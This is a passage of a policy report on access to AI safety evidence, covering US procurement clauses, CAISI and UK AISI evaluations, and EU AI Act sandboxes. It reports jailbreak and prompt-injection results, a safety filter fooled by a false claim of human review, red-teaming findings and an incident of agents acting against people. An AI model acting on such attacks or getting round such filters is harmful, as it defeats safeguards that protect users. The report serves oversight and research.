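The agency does get one source of information about an AI agent's behaviour, a summary from the vendor. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology blogger Zava (2026), describes the relevant paragraph, under which the summary must cover the intermediate actions that the system recorded, the sources it retrieved, its choices between models and any access by human reviewers. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. The text also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary would help an official find out which database an agent searched, but a researcher studying deception would want the raw record, since a summary may leave out the step that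 matters.

### Can the vendor use pilot data to repair a safety fault?

Both drafts let the vendor use Government Data to repair the system if the repair is part of serving that agency. The vendor may use the data to perform the contract, to provide support, and for anything else the contracting officer authorises in writing. If the benefits assistant started inventing appeal deadlines, for example, the vendor's engineers could read the transcripts, find the cause and correct the agency's version.

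They could not use the same transcripts to improve the model for everyone else. The March draft banned using Government Data for "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" AI models, or for marketing, sales or business strategy. The June draft kept the ban on model improvement and on specified business uses. GSA appears to have kept the core of these limits in the final September text, since a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed it as a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The OMB memo's ban on training applies in any case.

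The drafts were stricter than the memo. The memo might allow a vendor to adjust a safety filter after studying an agency's logs, because this doesn't necessarily involve training a model. Under the drafts, the adjustment would be an improvement made with Government Data, and the vendor would need written permission.

Ownership of the repair can cause a separate problem. The March draft gave the government exclusive use of "Custom Developments", meaning modifications a vendor makes specifically for the government under the contract. A new filter the vendor builds for the benefits office could count as one. The vendor would then need permission to install it for a hospital that uses the same model, even if the filter contained no government information.

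Lessons that engineers learn from government data are harder to control than copies of the data. An engineer who sees the assistant invent a deadline might suspect that the model handles dates badly, write 50 new test questions about parking fines, and confirm the fault without using any government text. Tillipman asks when a general lesson like this stops being a use of Government Data, and finds no answer in the June draft. She suggests a remedy based on the rules for contractors' conflicts of interest. If the people who handle government data also work on the commercial product, officials could infer misuse, and the vendor could rebut the inference with dated plans, separate teams or other evidence that it developed the improvement independently.

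That remedy works well for ordinary product features, where the worry is that a company profits from inside knowledge. It works less well for safety faults, because the public benefits when the vendor acts on what it learned, and separating the teams would slow that down. The written authorisation in the drafts suits safety faults better. An agency could grant it at the start for faults that might harm other users, on condition that the vendor removes personal and confidential details. Without it, a cautious company lawyer has reason to tell the engineers not to use the transcripts.

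### Can the agency give the data to researchers?

The drafts restricted what vendors may do with Government Data but placed no similar limit on the government. An agency that owns the transcripts can ordinarily give them to a university, subject to privacy, security and records law. If the vendor's licence forbids customers to publish performance tests, as some software licences do, the agency can argue that the government's data clause takes precedence over the licence. However, neither draft required an agency to share anything or mentioned safety research as a purpose.

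The vendor's documents are different from the agency's data. The March draft entitled the government to request existing documentation on the system's known biases, limitations and testing methods, but officials could not disclose confidential documents unless the law required it. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets to these duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). As the firm describes it, the exception covered documents about the product, so it would not have let a vendor withhold an embarrassing transcript, but it might have let one withhold its internal report on the same failure. An outside researcher could then see that the model failed without learning whether the company already knew.

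Agencies can also produce new evidence, because the final clause reserves the government's right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. The agency can test the version its own staff use, which may behave differently from the model on the vendor's public site. In the March draft, the agency's test questions and methods counted as Government Data. Unlike the standard federal data clause, that would protect a held-out test set even if the agency forgot to mark it. The March draft also let the agency withhold its methods from the vendor, which prevents a company from preparing for the test but also makes a poor result harder to contest.

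The timing of deletion may limit sharing more than ownership does. When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete Government Data and custom developments, including backups and fine-tuned model weights, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but an agency that ends a three-month pilot without exporting the transcripts could lose ones that a researcher has just requested. The March draft required tools for exporting conversations in standard formats. The deletion rule doesn't cover technical records outside the definition of Government Data, so the vendor could hold the only remaining evidence of how its filters behaved.

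### When the vendor must warn the agency

Every version of the clause has required the vendor to give notice within 72 hours, but the trigger has changed. In the March version, the trigger was a confirmed or suspected security incident, as federal information security law defines it. That is roughly an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks security rules. The March version also required the vendor to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, describes the June requirement as incident notification too. In the final text, according to Wiley, the trigger is a material violation of the clause itself.

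The vendor must also report any material change to the product that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. It has seven calendar days from when it identifies the change, so the notice may arrive well after staff have started using the altered model. The notice must describe the change, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

In the benefits pilot, if a subcontractor trains a model on officials' prompts, the prime contractor has probably violated the clause and has 72 hours to report it. If an update makes the assistant easier to trick into revealing personal details, the seven-day duty applies. But if the assistant has been giving made-up deadlines since the first day and the vendor discovers this in week six, neither duty clearly applies, because the model has not changed. The vendor only has to make "reasonable efforts"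 to have the model prioritise accuracy, so a false answer is not in itself a violation.

This leaves out a large class of safety faults. An agency that wants to hear about them has to add its own reporting term. Whether anyone outside the agency should hear about them is a matter for incident reporting systems. Other rules, such as those on cloud security, may still require a vendor to report a data breach.

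### What industry objected to, and what GSA changed

Companies mostly objected that the clause covered too much and departed from commercial practice. The June draft applied when a model "processed" government data, and CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, argued that nobody could tell when that had happened. GSA replaced this with a test based on what the government is buying, and exempted AI that contractors use only internally. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to revise the ownership terms and data definitions. The wider protection for Background Data and the new exclusions from Data Outputs partly met this request. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, had welcomed the June draft's narrower licence but still wanted narrower government ownership.

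Nvidia, which publishes AI models that others can download and run, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed. Duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, whereas the June draft tied them to a company's role in supplying the model.

The change is fair to a developer that never sees a government prompt, but it may make safety faults harder to repair. Suppose a contractor builds the benefits assistant on another company's downloadable model. The contractor holds the transcripts, but the developer has the expertise to correct the model for all its users. If the drafts' limits remain, the contractor would probably need the agency's permission to send the developer a transcript of a failure, unless the repair was necessary for the contract.

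GSA made concessions elsewhere but widened the government's power to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, while the final text allows it at any time. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the clause could discourage companies from selling to the government, and Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the proposal. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports testing for bias but objects to tests for "unsolicited ideological content" because contractors cannot know what that means. Her objection also matters for safety data, because vendors have more reason to limit what their systems record if they come to see government tests as political.

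### What a British department published

Britain's Department for Business and Trade trialled Microsoft's Copilot from October to December 2024, with 1,000 licences. Under Microsoft's standard terms for business customers, the customer keeps its rights in prompts and replies, and Microsoft does not use them to train its foundation models. The department therefore already had much of the control over content that GSA has sought by overriding vendors' terms.

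The department's evaluation, published in 2025, drew on a survey, interviews and usage data. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no firm evidence that the time they saved had made them more productive. About a fifth of survey respondents reported noticing hallucinations. The evaluation presents such findings as totals and short descriptions and does not include the conversations behind them.

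That may be enough for a purchasing decision, but a safety researcher would want to know whether the false statements appeared in meeting notes or in advice to ministers, how staff caught them, and how many went unnoticed.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish everything, since the prompts came from civil servants at work and could include confidential policy. But with some extra staff time, the department could have asked participants for permission to release a few dozen false answers, with names and sensitive details removed and a note on the task.

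## What happens to the results when governments test AI models?

When a government tests an AI model before release, the developer usually learns the results, and other agencies may too, but the public often learns nothing. CAISI has published reports on only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations, and since 2025 most of the reports have been about Chinese models.

### What is known about CAISI's agreements

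CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, it had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy.

According to the public description, a developer gives CAISI a model before or after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer can choose to use CAISI's findings to improve its product.

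Much less is public about what happens next. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in May that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or the controls it might impose on a model that did badly. NIST's announcement does not specify who decides whether to publish, whether a developer can veto or edit a report, or how long CAISI may keep the transcripts.

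The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Without seeing the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements promise confidentiality or are silent on publication. CAISI may publish whatever trade secret law allows if an agreement is silent, but needs the company's consent if it promises confidentiality.

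### The reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports large differences between DeepSeek's models and American ones. When evaluators made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The best American model solved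 over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The plan also called for assessments of American systems, but NIST mentions no instruction to publish those. This gives readers a reason to check the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. Because some of the benchmarks are private, readers can check only the results from the public ones.

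The value of private benchmarks became clearer with DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI used 16 benchmarks, including private ones, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek had conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper. Private tests are usually the better guide, but the choice of tests also affects the size of the gap, and only CAISI can see the private items.

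CAISI combines the benchmarks with an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so evaluators can compare models that did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance.

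Politics is only part of the reason the reports on Chinese models are public. CAISI can test many of these models without asking anyone, because their developers release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For its study of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it did not need to promise the developer secrecy in return for access.

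### American scores in reports about Chinese models

Results for American models do reach the public, but often as a yardstick. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of them, as percentages, are:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on a web browser's engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
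| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

CAISI obtained these American scores with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off but the safeguards trained into the models left on. The government has thus published hacking scores obtained this way for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first considered too risky for general release.

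The study also tested safeguards in the versions that ordinary customers use. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten longer exercises that required it to build an attack step by step. CAISI describes its methods in some detail, including the graphics processors it used. It does not release its private test questions, and it gives outside researchers charts and totals instead of transcripts.

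NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with UK AISI, gives less detail about individual American models. It covers a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the "most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. The text does not name the U.S. models or give their individual scores. On average, they ran code of their choosing in 20 of 41 browser exercises, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

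The two studies also report different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4% in the July assessment and 24% in the joint study released six days later. The gap is small, but larger than the stated margin of error would suggest. Different settings could explain it, though the joint study gives no reason. A researcher with the transcripts and run settings could probably find the cause in an afternoon.

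Findings about weaknesses in American products have tended to come from the companies. In September 2025, NIST directed readers to posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites describing security improvements each company had made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic disclosed that testers had fooled one of its filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. This is useful to other developers, and Anthropic did not have to reveal it. But a company chooses which of its flaws to disclose, and normally waits until it has fixed them.

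The two governments used to publish more directly. In late 2024 the US and British institutes released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. NIST still lists this work among the centre's publications. The reports named the models and gave scores in areas such as hacking and biology, so publication is at least possible when the developer agrees.

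### The red-teaming report that NIST did not release

Will Knight reported in *Wired* in August 2025 that NIST had never released its report on another exercise from the same period, though it had finished the report near the end of the Biden administration. His account relies partly on unnamed people who knew about the work.

The exercise was a form of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It took place in October 2024 at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of NIST's ARIA programme and with the testing organisation Humane Intelligence. Several dozen researchers spent two days attacking four systems: Meta's downloadable language model Llama, a tool for building AI models, a product that defends AI systems against attack, and Synthesia's generator of artificial video presenters. Staff from the companies took part.

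The teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They also tested NIST's guidance, because they had to classify the problems using its list of generative AI risks. Some of the categories were too vaguely defined to be much use in practice. A participant from Carnegie Mellon University told *Wired* that publication would have helped others learn how to apply the guidance in red teaming.

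*Wired*'s sources said NIST held back this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One former insider said that publishing had already become difficult under President Biden. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department commented, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is right, NIST did not withhold the report to protect company secrets or national security. The companies had joined an exercise with dozens of outside participants, and the findings about NIST's guidance contained no trade secrets.

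### The June 2026 pause

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's report.

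The reported reason was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern is serious because CAISI often tests models without their usual safeguards, so a criminal could learn from a detailed report which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking, and for what. Officials might also reasonably want to decide which findings to classify before releasing more, since they cannot take back what they publish.

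Bureaucratic motives also played a part. The *Journal* described the new order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

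Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

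Those conditions mainly protect a developer from leaks by officials, and a company would be foolish to hand over an unreleased model without them. The order neither forbids nor requires a public summary of the results. Officials are to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Researchers without security clearance would presumably receive little unless somebody prepared an unclassified version.

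The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that hold sensitive details about AI models give attackers a new target. It also warns that the government will miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for a covered model are too narrow.

### A senator's objection

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security efforts and praised the NSA's expertise. He also asked that CAISI be free to continue its mission and that officials let it publish its research "to the extent possible."

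Budd argued that a blanket pause would harm American interests as well as openness. Budd pointed out that developers already work with a range of outside testers, and that open findings help later researchers and benchmark designers. The argument also cited competition with China, since businesses had been able to use CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek to avoid insecure products.

Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, but the text is less clear. It lets the director decide which models are covered, and doesn't say who decides what is "appropriate" to share. An agency that wanted to publish could therefore argue that the decision isn't the NSA's alone, though an official who didn't want to share could cite the same ambiguity to refuse.

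### Publication resumed, mostly for Chinese models

CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks. It completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) announced it on 17 July. The Kimi K3 study followed on 23 July. NIST's list for the rest of the year also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

CAISI has also continued to publish methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on 24 November on evaluating uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. "SI" stands for "superintelligence", the term President Trump ordered agencies in September to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The public has until 22 February 2027 to comment on the draft.

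The pause was therefore short, at least for some kinds of work. NIST has listed no stand-alone report on an American model since June, but it had listed few before then, so the June instruction may not be the cause. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes hacking scores for American models, which suggests that officials do not consider overall scores like these too dangerous to release.

The new testing framework has been less open. The White House finalised it in August, and Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that the test metrics and reporting requirements were undisclosed. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Marcus (2026) recounts in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy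 sued for information about the framework and received 132 pages of records. There are good reasons to withhold test questions, but it is harder to see how security benefits from hiding whether a company must report its results or who may read them.

### Letting the developer choose

Another American arrangement let the company being tested decide what happened to the results. Before it became CAISI, the US AI Safety Institute agreed to develop evaluations with Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. The evaluations would cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for developers of any size.

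Scale AI said that a developer could test its model once and then choose whether to share the results with the US institute or its counterparts in other countries. This would spare the government from building a large testing service and let a small developer learn about its model's failures without revealing them. Some developers would probably not volunteer for a test on any other terms.

The drawback for safety research is that the shared results may be unrepresentative. If ten developers take a test and only the six who do well share their results, the institute would see no bad results and might conclude that the problem being tested for is rare. It could correct for this if Scale reported the number of tests and the spread of scores without naming developers, but Scale's announcement doesn't mention such a report.

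Under this plan, Scale, rather than the government, would hold the most complete set of results. That became more awkward in June 2025, when Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company. Meta's rivals might hesitate to leave evidence of their models' failures with Scale.

### Publication as a condition of entry

Developers agree to publication when they enter AITE, NIST's testing programme, so they cannot see their scores before deciding whether to make them public. NIST also plans to issue summary reports at least once a year.

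An organisation can also submit a data set and a task that others cannot see, and NIST tells it how leading models perform on them. For example, a hospital could learn how well several models read its scans without publishing the scans or giving them to the developers.

AITE started with three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. Mistakes on these tasks could be serious, particularly in an emergency, but publishing a low score wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. That makes it much easier to promise publication.

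The only model in the initial table is listed as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST (2026) aims eventually to test leading commercial and academic models on hundreds of tasks. It also cautions in its FAQ that results on the few current tasks may not carry over to new data. Even so, AITE shows that a public body can decide whether to publish results before anyone knows whose models will perform poorly.

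### Britain's mixture of private and public results

UK AISI gives developers private feedback and publishes selected findings. In a February 2024 statement of its approach, it said it would withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. According to a copy of the institute's yearly review on Longterm Wiki, its staff worked directly with developers to fix critical weaknesses before release.

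In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released results for five models under the names of colours, so readers could compare the models but not identify them. Its later Frontier AI Trends Report pools tests of more than 30 models. According to MLex's summary, the models had improved rapidly at cyber tasks and had overtaken PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology. Testers could still get past every model's safeguards, but doing so took 40 times as long as before.

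Pooling results lets the institute report bad news about the whole industry without losing any company's cooperation, and it probably makes developers more willing to accept demanding tests. It is less helpful to a hospital or bank choosing a model, because the buyer cannot tell which companies' safeguards took hours to break and which took minutes. Researchers also cannot connect the improvement with a particular company's methods.

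The institute does name models when it sees enough reason. It identified Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its report on the July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people, and it named Kimi K3 in the study with CAISI. Disclosing the incident also exposed the institute's own mistakes, which reflects well on its judgement. But it makes these choices case by case, and a developer entering a test in Britain can be less certain about publication than one entering AITE.

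### Sharing results between countries

National institutes share methods more readily than data. Their network has ten members, including the US, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covering topics including how to choose benchmarks, keep suitable logs and make evaluations comparable.

The Canadian institute went further in a companion article on what evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the article as a case for "maximum transparency" about a test's purpose and methods. Evaluators would withhold only sensitive details, such as data sets on chemical or biological weapons and information about jailbreaks. This rule is workable for public reports, but it doesn't settle whether one government may give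 the full transcripts to another. That depends on each agreement with a developer and on security rules.

Both countries can obtain the same weights for joint tests of downloadable models such as GLM-5.2. Britain depends on the companies for access to closed American models, and in September 2026 it learned how easily the US government could interrupt that access.

Politico reported that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes one explanation, that they are American companies. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, adds that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

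The companies did not object, according to Politico's account as summarised by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, so the White House request may not explain both cases.

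A government has a fair claim to examine a dangerous domestic technology before foreign officials do, even those of a close ally. But the order of testing affects what data exist. If American testers use most of the time before a fixed release date, British testers may have only days left or have to wait for the public version. Microsoft, which has agreements with both institutes, could face the same problem.

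The US administration soon withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House. They can still refuse, in which case Britain will have no early test results to publish, share or keep private.

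## What must companies share in return for a place in a public sandbox or test facility?

CAISI and UK AISI can offer a developer little beyond an expert test. A regulator that runs a sandbox can also offer advice on complying with the law, protection from fines and sometimes permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid. In return, the public should learn something from the trial. The regulator usually learns a good deal, but the company keeps considerable control over what anyone else learns.

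### What the EU offers

Europe has the most detailed rules. Article 57 of the EU AI Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. If a participant keeps to the agreed plan and follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. At the end, the participant can ask for written proof of what it did, and the bodies that later check the product must count that proof in its favour.

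The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the common rules for all AI Act sandboxes, would normally let small companies take part free of charge. Under the draft, finishing a sandbox does not amount to official approval of the product.

Suppose a start-up enters a sandbox to test its software, which sorts hospital referrals by urgency. It tries the software on 4,000 old referrals and finds that the software marked 12 urgent cases as routine. Other companies that make similar software would want to know what those 12 cases had in common.

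### The sandbox plan

The company and the authority first agree a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan must state the timetable, the aims, the legal requirements the two will examine and whether the trial uses personal data. It must include a procedure for reporting serious incidents only where the risks make one "necessary and appropriate". The company must also identify, as well as it can, which information in the plan might be confidential.

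During the trial, the authority would have to keep secure records of the activities and the system, and it could ask the company for more information. So the authority could obtain the 12 referrals if it needed them for supervision. Neither the Act nor the draft gives outside researchers a similar right.

### Who may read the exit report

After the trial, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The draft would give the authority two months to write it. The report would have to cover the main regulatory questions and how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and tools, benchmarks or safeguards that others could copy.

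An early paper on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site, proposed exit reports partly because lessons from different sandboxes are comparable only if authorities document them in a common way. But under Article 57, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, may see an exit report only if the company agrees. The public may see it only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree.

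This veto has much the same merits and drawbacks as Scale AI's plan to let developers choose whether to share their results. It may keep a start-up from staying away or hiding the 12 referrals from the regulator, but the next start-up may then never hear of them and may repeat the same mistake with real patients.

The draft would weaken the veto in two ways. If the company agrees to publication, the authority would have to publish the report without undue delay, so an official could not shelve it. The authority could also publish "key findings" that contain no confidential information, and the paragraph allowing this does not mention the company's consent. For example, the authority could perhaps report that the software tended to miss urgent cases when doctors used abbreviations, without naming the product.

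Under the draft, information could be disclosed unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential. This is a useful default, but the parties write the plan before the tests, when nobody knows what will go wrong. Read literally, the draft would leave most failures open to disclosure, because a company can hardly mark results that don't exist yet. In practice, a careful lawyer would try to mark all error analysis as confidential in advance. The authority could reject such a plan, but it might lose the applicant.

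### What authorities must publish anyway

Each authority must send annual reports covering progress, results, incidents, lessons and recommendations to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and the AI Board. Article 57 requires the authority to put the reports "or abstracts thereof" online, and no company can veto this. The draft is slightly stricter because it refers only to publishing the reports themselves.

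Article 57 does not require the authority's annual report to include test questions, outputs or error rates. A report could satisfy the law with one sentence about a medical product that had difficulty with abbreviations. If the authority suspends a trial because it cannot reduce a serious risk, it must inform the AI Office, but the Act does not require it to inform the public at that point.

The draft's rule on testing tools may be more useful to other teams. Authorities would have to publish technical specifications, benchmarks and testing tools developed in a sandbox if they proved relevant to compliance and publishing them did not infringe intellectual property rights. If the start-up and the regulator wrote 200 artificial referrals full of abbreviations, another company could test its own software on them. The start-up could object if it owned the rights in the test set, so it would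 help to agree on ownership in the plan.

### Personal data and business secrets

The 12 referrals also contain patient details. The EU AI Act's *Article 59 Further processing of personal data for developing certain AI systems* (2024) lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They can do so only if the project serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, transport or public services, and if artificial or anonymous data would be inadequate.

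The company must keep the data in an isolated environment under its own control. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside, and must delete personal data when its participation ends or the retention period expires. The test results stay in the company's technical documentation. The public gets a short summary of the project, its objectives and its "expected results", but the summary need not include the actual results.

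These limits protect patients, but deleting data makes some tests impossible to repeat. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that deletes its training data after checking whether its model reveals anything about individuals. If someone later asks to be erased, nobody can compare versions of the model trained with and without that person's records.

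Anonymous data can leave the sandbox more freely, but someone must show that they are anonymous. Brännvall and colleagues warn that a failed attempt to identify people may only mean that the test was weak. A test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 could easily miss a leak that affects a few people in 1,000. For the referral software, invented cases that reproduce the same fault would probably be safer to publish than edited real ones.

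Article 78 of the EU AI Act adds a general duty of confidentiality. Authorities must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and their own investigations. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers, and must delete the data once they no longer need them for that purpose. A regulator that wanted to build a permanent archive of AI failures for researchers would therefore need a firmer legal basis than a general interest in future risks.

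Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. If the start-up's software were already in use at other hospitals, a regulator could warn them about the missed cases even if the company had refused to publish its exit report. The article also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that protect it adequately.

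### Testing without a sandbox

A company can also test some high-risk systems in the real world without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, it must submit a test plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test can last up to six months and may be extended for another six.

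This route produces less public knowledge than a sandbox. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the authorities and the Commission can see the registration unless the company agrees to make it public. Article 60 does not require an exit report. The company gives up the sandbox's protection from fines, but a large firm with good lawyers may not need it. In 2026 the EU extended this route from a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing, to AI in many regulated products.

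### Delays and unfinished rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The first annual report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will owe one in August 2028.

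The confidentiality rules in Article 78 took effect much earlier, on 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amendments did not change the rules on exit reports or annual reports, so the company's veto remains.

They did add one potentially important scheme, which lets the AI Office set up its own sandbox for certain systems, including many where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. A leading developer could therefore bring its own chatbot or agent to a single European regulator. However, small and medium-sized companies would have priority, and the Act does not require the AI Office to open such a sandbox.

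The detailed rules took longer than planned. The Commission asked for comments on its draft until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*), and the EU's data protection supervisor responded in March (EDPS, 2026). The Commission had not adopted a final version by April (European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus then widened the subjects that the rules must cover, so the default in favour of disclosure could still change.

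### Europe's testing facilities

The EU also pays for places where companies can try AI on real equipment. Four Testing and Experimentation Facilities began work in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million from the EU and national funders. Each is a network of sites serving one sector: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, TEF-Health for healthcare, and CitCom.ai for cities. A company could test a weeding robot in a field or a diagnostic tool with a hospital.

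The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, whose standard grant agreement, much like the EU's research grants, gives the funder no ownership of the results. This settles ownership between the Commission and the organisations that run the facilities, but a company that books a test has a separate service contract. That contract would normally give the company the test report and require the facility to keep it confidential. The facility may still have claims to the test methods and to any data set it supplied.

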